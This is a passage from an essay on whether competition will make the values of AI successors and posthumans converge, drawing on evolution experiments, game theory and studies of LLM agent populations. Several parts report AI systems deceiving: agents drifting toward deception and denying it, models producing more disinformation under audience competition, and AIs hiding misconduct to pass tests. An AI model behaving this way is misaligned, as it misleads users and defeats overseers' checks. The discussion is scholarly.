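In this case, intense competition kept a population from finding something that would have been very good for it. The same could happen to a value. For example, a habit of keeping promises to weaker parties might pay off only once a lineage has worked out whom to trust. Lineages with the habit may lose out in a rush for territory before it becomes useful, even though it might have spread in a calmer period.

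### Starting further apart

Lenski's populations were all close relatives. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, used strains that had been evolving separately for far longer. They took four natural strains of *E. coli*, the most different of which shared only 57 per cent of their genes. From each they made three variants, each with a single added mutation, to compare the effects of old and recent differences. The four strains and their 12 variants served as founders. Three copies of each founder evolved in each of four kinds of food for 2,000 generations, making 192 populations in all.

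Ancestry still affected fitness at the end of the experiment. In two of the four foods, differences among the original strains contributed more to final fitness than all the adaptation during the experiment. Much of that was because some strains were fitter to begin with. But even when Smith and colleagues looked only at how much each population had improved, the original strain made a significant difference in three of the four foods. Chance generally had small effects.

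Among close relatives, the less fit tended to catch up. In 15 of 16 comparisons within a strain, founders with higher initial fitness gained less. This fits the fading model, in which the pull toward the optimum weakens as a trait gets closer to it. Smith and colleagues found no such pattern among the four original strains. The strains' positions on the family tree didn't predict their progress either. Only 3 of 48 tests found a connection, about as many as would be expected by chance. Distant ancestry had an effect, but nobody could have predicted what it would be.

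The experiment doesn't prove that these differences are permanent. If a difference had a half-life of 5,000 generations, about three quarters of it would remain after 2,000, and the populations would seem not to be converging. The failure of distant strains to catch up is better evidence against simple fading, but it isn't conclusive because there were only four strains.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found mixed results. When researchers crossed two very different yeasts and let 230 of the offspring strains adapt, later evolution largely erased the earlier differences. But two closely related viruses had quite different capacities for further improvement, and five populations of algae responded to extra carbon dioxide in two starkly different ways. Blount and colleagues judge overall that selection can overcome differences in history up to a point,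 but less so the longer lineages have been apart and the more their past environments differed.

Comparisons between wild species cover longer periods than experiments do, but with worse controls. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out. A woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while an aye-aye uses its teeth and one very long finger. Millions of years of selection for the same job have made the two converge in what they do, but not in the body parts they do it with. A future mind could likewise have something that serves the same function as love but is as different from it as a finger is from a beak.

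Lists of such cases can't show how common convergence is, because biologists rarely know how many lineages faced a problem and failed to evolve the usual solution. Sabre teeth appeared in at least five lineages of mammals, but elephants' trunks and chameleons' way of life evolved only once. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats, ended up with flightless parrots and giant snails rather than animals much like those of other countries.

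Despite these gaps, Blount and colleagues see a fairly consistent trend in both the laboratory and the wild. Close relatives facing the same conditions tend to evolve in the same way, and more often through changes in the same genes. Distant relatives are more likely to evolve different solutions.

This trend supports the argument from descent more than the argument from competition. Groups of posthumans that separated a few thousand years ago would still have very similar brains, so selection would be working on similar material. An AI successor would presumably differ much more, though how much more is unclear, since present models learn from human writing and their answers on tests express some fairly human values. But people designed those tests, and the similarity may not hold under other conditions, just as bacteria that matched on glucose did not match on maltose.

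### Ancestry and behaviour in primates

Behaviour can also follow ancestry for a long time. Macaques live in snowy Japanese mountains, Indian cities and Indonesian rainforests. In nearly all of these places, females stay in the group they were born into and most males leave. Chimpanzees usually do the opposite. Orang-utans share forests with macaques but spend most of their time alone, so the forest doesn't determine how sociable an ape or monkey is.

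Grabowski and colleagues point out that related species often resemble one another because they are adapting to similar ways of life, so this isn't yet evidence that behaviour fades slowly. Macaques eat similar foods and have similar bodies wherever they live, and orang-utans need a great deal of fruit. To measure the effect of ancestry itself, researchers have to work out what each species' way of life would favour and then see whether relatives still depart from it in the same direction. If they do, ancestry is slowing their adaptation; otherwise, they may be alike simply because they have the same optimum.

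The same problem would arise in a comparison of successors. If, a million years from now, all posthumans cared more about children than all AIs did, the difference might be left over from the posthumans' primate ancestry, or it might exist because posthumans still had children and AIs didn't.

Field experiments show that some inherited traits can change quickly when circumstances do. Blount and colleagues mention guppies that evolved to mature and reproduce more slowly after researchers moved them away from predators. The results were quite repeatable, but the guppies all belonged to one species and often shared the genetic variation that selection acted on.

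### Which values are like fitness

Fitness reflects the combined effect of all a population's traits on how well it competes in an environment, so two populations can be equally fit for different reasons. Smith and colleagues expect populations to converge more in fitness than in the traits that produce it, and more in those traits than in genes. For successors, the best equivalent of fitness is general competence at gaining and keeping resources. Posthumans and AIs might well become equally competent at this without sharing any aims.

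Patience, caution about shared disasters and a willingness to face facts are probably the attitudes most closely tied to fitness. Differences in them should have a fairly short half-life, except where different circumstances favor different levels of them.

Many other values seem more like cell size. Selection pushed cell size in the same direction in all twelve populations, but they ended up at different sizes. Diligence could easily be like this. Every surviving lineage may have to be more hard-working than a lazy ancestor was, while some remain much less diligent than others because they make up for it by being better organised. Loyalty, curiosity and respect for authority may behave similarly. All of them have some effect on success, but a lineage can compensate for having less of one with more of another.

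Cell size also shows that the history of one lineage can be a misleading guide to what selection favours. Within each population, fitness rose with cell size over time, by about 1.06 for each extra femtolitre. But when Lenski and Travisano compared different populations at the same date, the slope was only 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero, so populations with bigger cells weren't reliably fitter. Someone who had studied only one population would probably have concluded that bigger cells explained its rise in fitness.

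Human history is in many ways like an experiment run only once. Hanson's favourite example of selection changing values is the growth of hierarchy and obedience as farming spread. But their growth alongside farming doesn't establish that more hierarchical societies always win, or that every successful lineage must end up with as much hierarchy as Sumer had.

Some values don't affect success, such as a preference for proofs over songs that take the same resources to produce. Selection doesn't favor either side of such a difference, so on average the original gap remains.

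### From bacteria to minds

Each of Lenski's populations has its own flask, so a fitter one can't drive a slightly less fit one to extinction. If two populations one standard deviation above and below the average shared a flask, and their scores carried over to direct competition, the fitter would go from half the bacteria to 99 per cent in about two weeks. Posthumans and AIs would probably compete for the same energy and territory, so the weaker lineage might disappear long before its values had converged with anyone's. The survivors would then agree closely because the weaker lineage had been eliminated, and the half-life would be irrelevant.

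An engineer who understood citrate could have given all twelve populations the ability to eat it without waiting 31,500 generations. Most of the citrate-eating *E. coli* that researchers have occasionally found in nature had picked up a loop of DNA from outside. Posthumans and AIs could similarly copy useful designs from each other. This would let them escape poor solutions that their histories had led them into, and it ought to speed up convergence in skills.

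It would less obviously speed up convergence in values, because a mind, unlike a bacterium evolving to eat citrate, can refuse to change. A mother who learns that her lineage would grow faster if she loved her children less may decline the edit, and may spend resources to make sure her descendants decline it too.

The environments differ as well. Every flask receives the same sugar at the same time each day, which is about as favorable to convergence as conditions can be. Successors would live in different places, and what counted as success would depend largely on what others around them were doing.

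The greatest uncertainty is about distance in origin. The "distant" strains in these experiments belong to one species and share little more than half their genes. An AI has no genes to compare, and nobody has a scale for comparing its distance from a human with a chimpanzee's. The biological trend suggests that larger differences in origin last longer, but an AI successor lies well outside the range of the data.

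Converting a half-life from generations to years also requires deciding what counts as an AI generation, which isn't obvious. If it is a new model that a company trains each year, a half-life of 100 generations is a century. If it is a copy with a small edit, and successful copies make further copies every few minutes, half the difference could be gone within a day.

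## Whether competition leads to one set of values or several

Half-life calculations assume a fixed optimum. That assumption fits bacteria in a flask fairly well, but it fits minds that deal with one another much less well. Keeping promises helps someone among people who keep theirs and is ruinous among cheats, so the best way to behave depends on how most others already behave. Two populations can therefore face identical selection and end up with different values.

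### A game with two endings

The simplest case is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose everyone in a large population inherits a habit of cooperating or defecting and meets the others at random. Two cooperators get 4 offspring each. A cooperator who meets a defector gets none, and a defector gets 3 whoever she meets.

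If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 4p offspring and a defector 3. Cooperators therefore do better only when p is above 75 per cent. Their share in the next generation is

p′ = 4p² / (4p² + 3(1 − p))

A population that starts with 80 per cent cooperators has 94 per cent after ten generations and over 99 per cent after twenty. One that starts with 70 per cent has fewer than 1 per cent after ten.

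In the fading model, the gap between two lineages with the same optimum shrinks. Here, a gap of 10 percentage points grows to about 93 in ten generations and eventually to almost 100, even though both populations play the same game for the same rewards. If posthumans started at 80 per cent because of something in their primate ancestry, and AI successors started at 70, selection would widen that inherited difference in the same way.

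The defectors have 3 offspring each, instead of the 4 they would have if everyone cooperated. But they can't switch to cooperating one at a time, because a lone cooperator leaves no offspring. About three quarters of them would have to switch together, which might happen by chance in a tiny colony but won't in a population of billions.

Contact between the two populations could remove the difference, depending on the kind of contact. If they stay separate and compete for territory, the cooperators grow a third faster per generation and should take over. If the two populations are the same size and start mixing at random after ten generations, about 47 per cent of the combined population cooperates. That is well below 75 per cent, so cooperation dies out everywhere, even though the cooperators had been more successful.

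### Traits that do better when they are rare

Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it is. In the stag hunt, cooperation does better the more common it is. In nature, nearly all the shells in most snail species coil in the same direction. A snail that coils the other way has trouble mating because its organs are on the wrong side, so whichever direction is common stays common.

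Other traits do better when they are rare. Suppose two peaceful animals share food and get 3 units each, an aggressive one takes 4 from a peaceful one and leaves it 1, and two aggressive ones fight and get nothing. If a fraction p of the population is peaceful, peaceful animals average 1 + 2p units and aggressive ones 4p, which are equal when p is one half. Otherwise the rarer type gets more food and spreads, so every mixed population moves towards half and half.

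In this case the starting point doesn't affect the outcome, but the outcome permanently includes two kinds of animal. Competition could similarly bring posthumans and AI successors to a single stable arrangement without giving them the same values. Their ancestry might still determine which of them took which role.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a December 2025 talk he gave, that fierce competition needn't make everyone alike. Plankton species compete hard for much the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Under frequency-dependent selection, when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. An organism also has a limited energy budget, so it can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for more.

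This is good evidence that competition doesn't always produce uniformity. It is weaker evidence about values, since, as Millidge says, plankton presumably have none. Many specialised kinds of AI could fill different niches and still all have the same values.

The essayist who writes as interstice argues that earlier events can affect which stable arrangement future agents reach. Many arrangements could be stable, because most of what these agents compete with will be other agents. Living things still carry genes and behaviour hundreds of millions of years old, despite fairly harsh competition the whole time.

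The genetic code is a good example of path dependence. Nearly all organisms use the same table to translate DNA into protein. Other tables can work, since a few microbes use slightly different ones, but most changes to the table would damage thousands of proteins at once. However, some old features may have lasted because they are useful. Animals have kept their eyes near their mouths for a very long time, probably because it helps them see what they eat. A feature's age is evidence of path dependence only if an alternative would have worked about as well.

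Researchers treat the matter as unsettled. The announcement *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria* lists among its topics whether future civilizations have several quite different basins of attraction. A basin is the set of starting points that lead to the same attractor, like the shares above 75 per cent in the stag hunt. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can settle into equilibria that preserve their citizens' welfare. If he is right, a state that neglects its humans to build more technology need not always win. But his argument assumes, among other conditions, that only two states compete, so it may not hold for more.

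### When unselfish preferences survive

The players in these games inherit habits. Economists have also studied players who inherit preferences and then choose what to do. Selection still depends only on the number of offspring, so it favours a preference only through the behaviour that the preference produces.

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators have 2 offspring each, two defectors have 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 3 and the cooperator has none. Defecting then brings one extra offspring whatever the other player does. If players meet at random, a habit of cooperating dies out however common it is at first.

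Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, asked whether it matters if players can see what others want. Suppose loyal people like to cooperate only with each other. If everyone can see who is loyal, two loyal people get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1 each. The loyal never do worse than the selfish and sometimes do better, so they spread. If nobody can see who is loyal, a selfish person can get 3 by exploiting a loyal one who trusts her, so the loyal lose out to the selfish.

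They proved more generally that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means mutual cooperation. When players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could have more offspring by changing only her own action. Even a small chance of seeing the other's preferences can destabilize some inefficient outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

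The stag hunt illustrates why recognition helps. Suppose a population of defectors contains a few mutants that cooperate only when they recognise each other. They get 4 in those meetings and 3 in all others, so they can spread without first making up 75 per cent of the population. Recognition can therefore stop a population's starting point from determining where it ends up.

Two things limit how reassuring this is. First, any preferences that produce efficient behaviour will do, even unkind ones. Second, the preferences must be hard to fake, since a cheat who can pass for loyal does better than anyone. Humans rely on blushing, gossip and long acquaintance to spot cheats. AIs might inspect each other's code, but inferring a mind's aims from its parameters is still difficult.

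Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden and instead let people meet their own type more often than chance would bring about. This happens whenever children grow up among relatives. They considered a person whose satisfaction from doing x when her partner does y is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the number of offspring she actually has, and π(x, x) is the number she would have if her partner did the same as she does. The weight κ runs from 0, for someone purely selfish, to 1, for someone who always asks what would happen if everybody acted that way.

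If her partner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ, so she prefers to cooperate when κ is above one half. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1, which gives the same threshold.

Alger and Weibull measured the tendency to meet one's own type by an index σ, the chance that a member of a rare new type meets her own type minus the chance that anyone else meets that type. They found that selection favours a degree of morality κ equal to σ, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are unstable. When meetings are random, σ is zero and selection favours selfishness. Between full siblings, σ is about one half.

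When agents are more likely to meet their own type, the starting mix also has less effect on the outcome. In the stag hunt, cooperation spreads once its share exceeds (0.75 − σ)/(1 − σ). This threshold is 75 per cent at σ = 0 and 50 per cent at σ = 0.5. From σ = 0.75 upwards, cooperation wins from any starting share, so there is only one possible outcome.

### AIs that deal mainly with their own copies

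Neither result is about AI, so applying them to AIs is inference. If an AI with slightly edited aims copies itself many times and does nine tenths of its business with those copies, σ is about 0.9. Selection should then favour helping another agent whenever the recipient gains more than about 1.1 times what the helper loses. For human siblings, the recipient has to gain about twice what the helper loses. Competition could therefore make AIs considerably less selfish towards one another than people are.

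This difference would come from copying, not from being artificial. Emulations also copy themselves, so selection should push their values in the same direction. Posthumans who still had siblings would move that way more slowly.

Outsiders may not gain much. An AI that couldn't tell its copies from strangers would treat both with the same consideration. But copies can probably recognise one another quite easily, so selection could favour generosity only towards other copies. The cells of a human body are an extreme example. They have nearly identical genes and will die when that benefits the body, and some specialise in killing intruders.

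Running on the same model isn't enough either. Two copies may work for rival firms with opposite instructions, and if the instructions determine which copy prospers, selection acts on the instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for group games. In one game, the players decide whether to pay into a common fund. Groups made up entirely of selfish strategies by GPT-5.4 Mini did almost as badly as the game allows, even though the same model wrote them all. Selfish strategies by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did fairly well together. Evidently, a shared origin doesn't make AI agents treat each other as family when they are instructed otherwise.

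### Whether competition would recreate friendship, care and play

Millidge thinks much of what people value would evolve again among competing AIs, because fierce competition already produced it once. Affection and friendship help animals survive because friends help each other out of trouble. Play and curiosity make an animal explore, which any learner has to do. Anger makes animals punish cheats, and envy discourages the large gaps in power that would let one individual ignore everybody else. He notes that many animals have something like these drives, and that cooperation has evolved many times independently.

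He gives the same kind of explanation for abstract values. Honour, justice and charity are ways for a society to teach cooperation to members who aren't born knowing how it works. Liberalism let large numbers of people work together without agreeing about religion. A society of AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

Mammals inherited some of their emotions from common ancestors, so affection in dogs and in people is not fully independent evidence that competition favors affection. Millidge's argument is stronger for cooperation itself, because ants and bacteria cooperate without any detected affection.

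He expects these values to appear only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly comparable power, so that several together can restrain any one of them. They must have something to gain from each other, remember how others behaved, and be able to communicate. Cheating must be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. The agents must also stay separate, and must lack the computing power to work out the best move in every situation, so that they need general rules such as "don't steal".

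Any of these conditions might fail for AIs. One AI could become much stronger than the others, although Millidge points out that being stronger than any one rival falls far short of being stronger than all of them combined. AIs might read each other's minds so well that cheating disappears, along with the values that guard against it. Two AIs might merge instead of trading. If one cares only about paperclips and another only about staplers, they will have less to trade than humans, who want many different things.

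Memory changes the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are those above and each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, a pair plays five rounds on average. A player who starts by cooperating and then copies her partner's last move gets 10 on average against someone like herself and 4 against a constant defector. The defector gets 7 against her and 5 against another defector. The copying strategy therefore spreads if more than a quarter of the population uses it, and otherwise dies out. Repetition thus makes cooperation a possible outcome alongside universal defection, which is the only outcome without repetition. This is a more accurate description than Millidge's claim that cooperation becomes the best strategy once agents keep meeting.

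#### Is strategic cooperation friendship?

In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from cooperating because it is useful. People who cooperate because it is useful will betray their allies as soon as it stops being useful. Someone who cooperates out of learned habit may take a little longer to notice the opportunity, but the commenter didn't count that as friendship either, because people drop learned habits easily. A child who always asks her parents for lifts, for example, stops asking once she has grown up. On this view, a capable AI wouldn't need friendship, curiosity or play. It could work out when exploring was useful and explore then.

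Other commenters thought Millidge expected too much convergence. One suggested that evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another said that machines might show trust and form coalitions that left humans out. He added that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third pointed to how humans, who can be very kind to their equals, have treated other animals.

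In reply, Millidge claimed only that competition can produce goodness and that it did so in human evolution, not that it always or systematically does. He still thought cooperation might be a fairly large attractor, but accepted that it need not include humans or lead to values that people consider good.

The commenter is right that cooperation for gain isn't friendship, but Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result gives a reason to doubt that selection among clever agents would leave only cooperation for gain. If others can see that an agent is loyal only while loyalty benefits it, they will hesitate to rely on it in a crisis. An agent that really cares about its partners could then attract better ones. The mind-reading that Millidge expects to make human values unnecessary might therefore favour real loyalty, at least as long as nobody can fake it.

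But a partner can be reliable without being warm. An AI that could bind itself irrevocably to a contract would be as good a partner as a devoted friend, and possibly a better one. Selection would favor friendship only where it was the easiest way to be trustworthy. It may well have been the easiest way for mammals that already had maternal love to build on, but binding contracts may be easier for an AI.

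### Populations of language-model agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early selection experiment on AI agents, which decided how much to donate to one another. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5, and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

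Vallinder and Hughes got different results from different models under the same rules. But Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effects of selection from those of mutation bias. If Claude tends to make each new strategy slightly more generous than the last, generosity will rise even if generous agents have no advantage.

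Later experiments varied the rules as well as the models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When each game was played only once, nearly all of the recent models defected. The average payoff was 7 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 100 (full cooperation). Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to the models that did best, and the average payoff fell to 2. The older GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time in most of the games, was among the models that lost users.

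The same kind of selection had the opposite effect when the rules supported cooperation. It raised payoffs from 59 to 99 when models played repeatedly with the same partner, from 70 to 100 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and from 80 to nearly 100 when contracts let them pay each other for cooperating.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these rules. They started their simulations with equal shares of the six models, so the results don't show what would happen if nearly everyone defected at the start.

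The models mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating, and hardly ever cited social norms or a dislike of inequality. But the prompts had told every model to maximise its own points, so these reasons may reflect the instructions more than the models' values. That weakens the support they give to the view that AI cooperation is strategic.

Willis and colleagues found that group size can matter a great deal. They simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be selfish or public-spirited. Users then tended to copy those who earned more. The players could not talk to each other or see who had done what. The averages after 2,000 generations were as follows, with welfare measured from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best.

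| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Part of the reason is that contributors get back less of their own money in larger groups. The common-fund game doubles each contribution and divides it among the group, so a contributor gets back half her money in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and such groups do very well. This weak tendency for similar agents to be grouped together disappears in a group of 64.

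Their runs don't seem to have split between cooperative and selfish endings. If the 40 per cent in the table were an average of runs in which everyone was public-spirited and runs in which nobody was, the standard error over 100 runs would be about 5 points, but they report 1 point. Each combination of game and group size apparently produced one typical mixture, though they did not set out to compare different starting mixtures.

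#### Starting mixtures and base models

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, running each simulation 500 times. In each run, more successful attitudes tended to replace less successful ones until only one attitude was left.

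When each attitude started with four agents, chance alone would have let aggression take over in 33 per cent of runs. It did so in 2 to 27 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. When eight of the twelve started out aggressive, chance alone would have given 67 per cent. The percentages of runs in which aggression took over were:

| Model | Plain request | Disguised as a real-world scenario | After the model criticised its own strategy |
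|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |

All twelve figures are below 67, so aggression did worse than chance even with a large head start. When Zúñiga Bolívar made each move come out wrong 10 per cent of the time, aggression took over from the same start in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Only three of these twelve figures were above 67, and in a population of 12 a majority often wins simply because it is a majority.

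The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically in several of these populations. When Claude wrote the strategies in response to a plain request, these two types cooperated with each other about 99 per cent of the time, and each took over in 49 per cent of runs from an equal start. Selection removed the aggressive agents, and chance determined which of the other two took over. Chance would also decide between any two sets of values that led to the same behaviour.

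Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with which company made the model, but the prompt looks about as important in his own figures. Asking Claude to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised aggressive takeovers from 12 to 59 per cent, a larger change than the difference between any two models given the same prompt. He also grants that Google's two models differ considerably, and that each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so some of the differences may come from programming.

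Other experiments find differences between base models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine models in the same network with the same incentives and found markedly different levels of cooperation. Altered versions of a model behaved differently from the original. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that models from different Chinese laboratories settle into different cooperative equilibria.

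These differences may not last from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative of the three that Vallinder and Hughes tested, but its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The two studies used different games, which may explain part of the reversal. In contrast, with a plain request and an equal start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same result as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in an earlier study of the same design.

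All these agents were trained on human writing, which includes decades of books and articles about the prisoner's dilemma. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament of the game, won by a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. When a model recommends a similar strategy, the recommendation may come from reasoning about which strategies do well, or from accounts of Axelrod's tournament in its training data.

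## Whether selection will act on values, and for how long

The agents in these simulations multiplied or died out under rules that researchers had written, but nobody has written such rules for the AI industry. Companies release models, customers adopt some and ignore others, and armies buy whatever they think will help them win. Researchers disagree about whether this is the kind of selection that would shape the values of AI successors.

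In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will act on AIs' values because AIs will meet the conditions for selection. AIs will vary, since an army and an advertising agency need different things. New models will resemble old ones, even when engineers train them from scratch, because engineers reuse the designs and data that worked. And people will copy some AIs more than others.

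Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to win. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may hardly ever break the law, but unlike the first, it can do so when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. Its owner does better, so other firms copy it.

By "selfish" he means only that an AI behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes a clerk's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a clerk is. So if his argument works, we learn how successful AIs will behave, but much less about what they will want.

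### Natural selection or breeding

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine* that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Some dogs have more puppies than others, and puppies take after their parents. But owners kill dogs that attack them and breed from the ones that obey, so many breeds have become meek. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates.

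AIs would "go feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, but they don't think it describes the present industry, in which people decide which models to build and release. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas genes change mostly through small, random mutations.

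Hendrycks doubts that AI companies are free to choose which models they breed. A company under competitive pressure picks the model that will keep it in business, even if it would have preferred a safer one, so he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for disasters. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

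The airline example depends on everyone finding out when a plane crashes. An AI might mislead its customers for years before anyone noticed. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a population in which new AIs inherit beliefs from old ones, vary at random and spread according to their test results. If selection rewards only test results, those results improve without any improvement in the underlying values. The model is simple, treating beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, but selecting AIs by test results does have this weakness.

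In reply to one version of this worry, Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how it became selfish. They are right about deliberate deception, but a model that passes by luck, or for reasons its makers misunderstand, also gets copied.

When people do discover a fault, they may remove every copy that has it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which human responses affect how fast AIs reproduce. All the instances of a lineage share the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so one flaw can get them all removed. Over the long run, selection works against shared risks of this kind, so it should favour AIs that avoid serious scandal, whether by behaving well or by hiding their misconduct.

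Selective breeding matters for the comparison with posthumans mainly because it gives AIs and posthumans different selectors. Dogs and wolves diverged from a shared ancestor because people chose which dogs would breed. Users' demands select AIs, as Heylighen argues, and training on feedback adapts AIs to those demands without the market first having to eliminate bad products. Even very strong selection of this kind could fail to bring AI values closer to posthuman ones, because it pushes AIs towards whatever customers want in a servant and puts no such pressure on the customers.

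### What competition has done to models so far

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small versions of Qwen and Llama to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between competing messages and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and the audience's reasons, and had a further model look for faults in its new messages. The percentages of messages with each fault were:

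| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in a post | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

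Nine of the ten faults became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but from a low base. Llama's disinformation there fell, although its posts became more popular.

The link between dishonesty and success is also weaker than the title suggests. With a simpler training method, which used the winning messages without the audience's reasons, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but its win rate against the untrained model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If dishonesty were what made pitches succeed, the win rate should have risen more.

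*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift among six language-model agents that revised their own strategies as they competed in 50 scenarios. Without other guidance, the agents moved towards deception, even where honest strategies could still succeed, and they increasingly excused or denied it. But these agents changed themselves, so the result is evidence about learning under competition rather than about one kind of agent replacing another.

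Pilgrim and colleagues let some agents replace others. They gave twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and set them sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent earned 100 units per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of the instructions given to one of the five most profitable agents. No agent was told the rules or how well it was doing.

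Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second. In a control group, where agents disappeared at random, it rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which could have been noise.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though wrong answers earned nothing, because working out a sum takes words, and agents that used a lot of words went bankrupt. The same could happen to a value that makes no difference to success, if it depends on something that does. For example, a taste for long conversations might disappear because they also use a lot of words.

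However, all the agents ran on the same unchanged model. Selection altered their instructions and behaviour, but not whatever Claude itself values. The other experiments also measured what models wrote, so none of them has yet shown competition changing what an AI values for its own sake.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Even if AIs go feral, or posthumans and AIs compete with no breeder in charge, selection might never act on their values. An agent that sees a rival succeeding can copy the rival's strategy, whatever their values, and use the gains for its own aims later. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, traces this argument to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it and called its premise the strategy-stealing assumption.

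For example, a posthuman lineage that wants to build concert halls and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might both spend a million years acquiring energy, territory and defences before making many concert halls or paperclips.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could go badly for agents with good values. In an arms race, both sides waste resources and both would rather stop, so a treaty they could trust would solve the problem. The problem is harder when some values are themselves a disadvantage and their holders can't or won't copy the winner.

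His most worrying example is an agent that wants only to grow. When it reaches a galaxy, it burns everything there to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. It would then reach a star 100,000 light years away more than a thousand years before its rivals. The paperclip maker wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. It would gladly sign a treaty with the builders of concert halls, but the agent that wants only to grow would gain nothing by signing.

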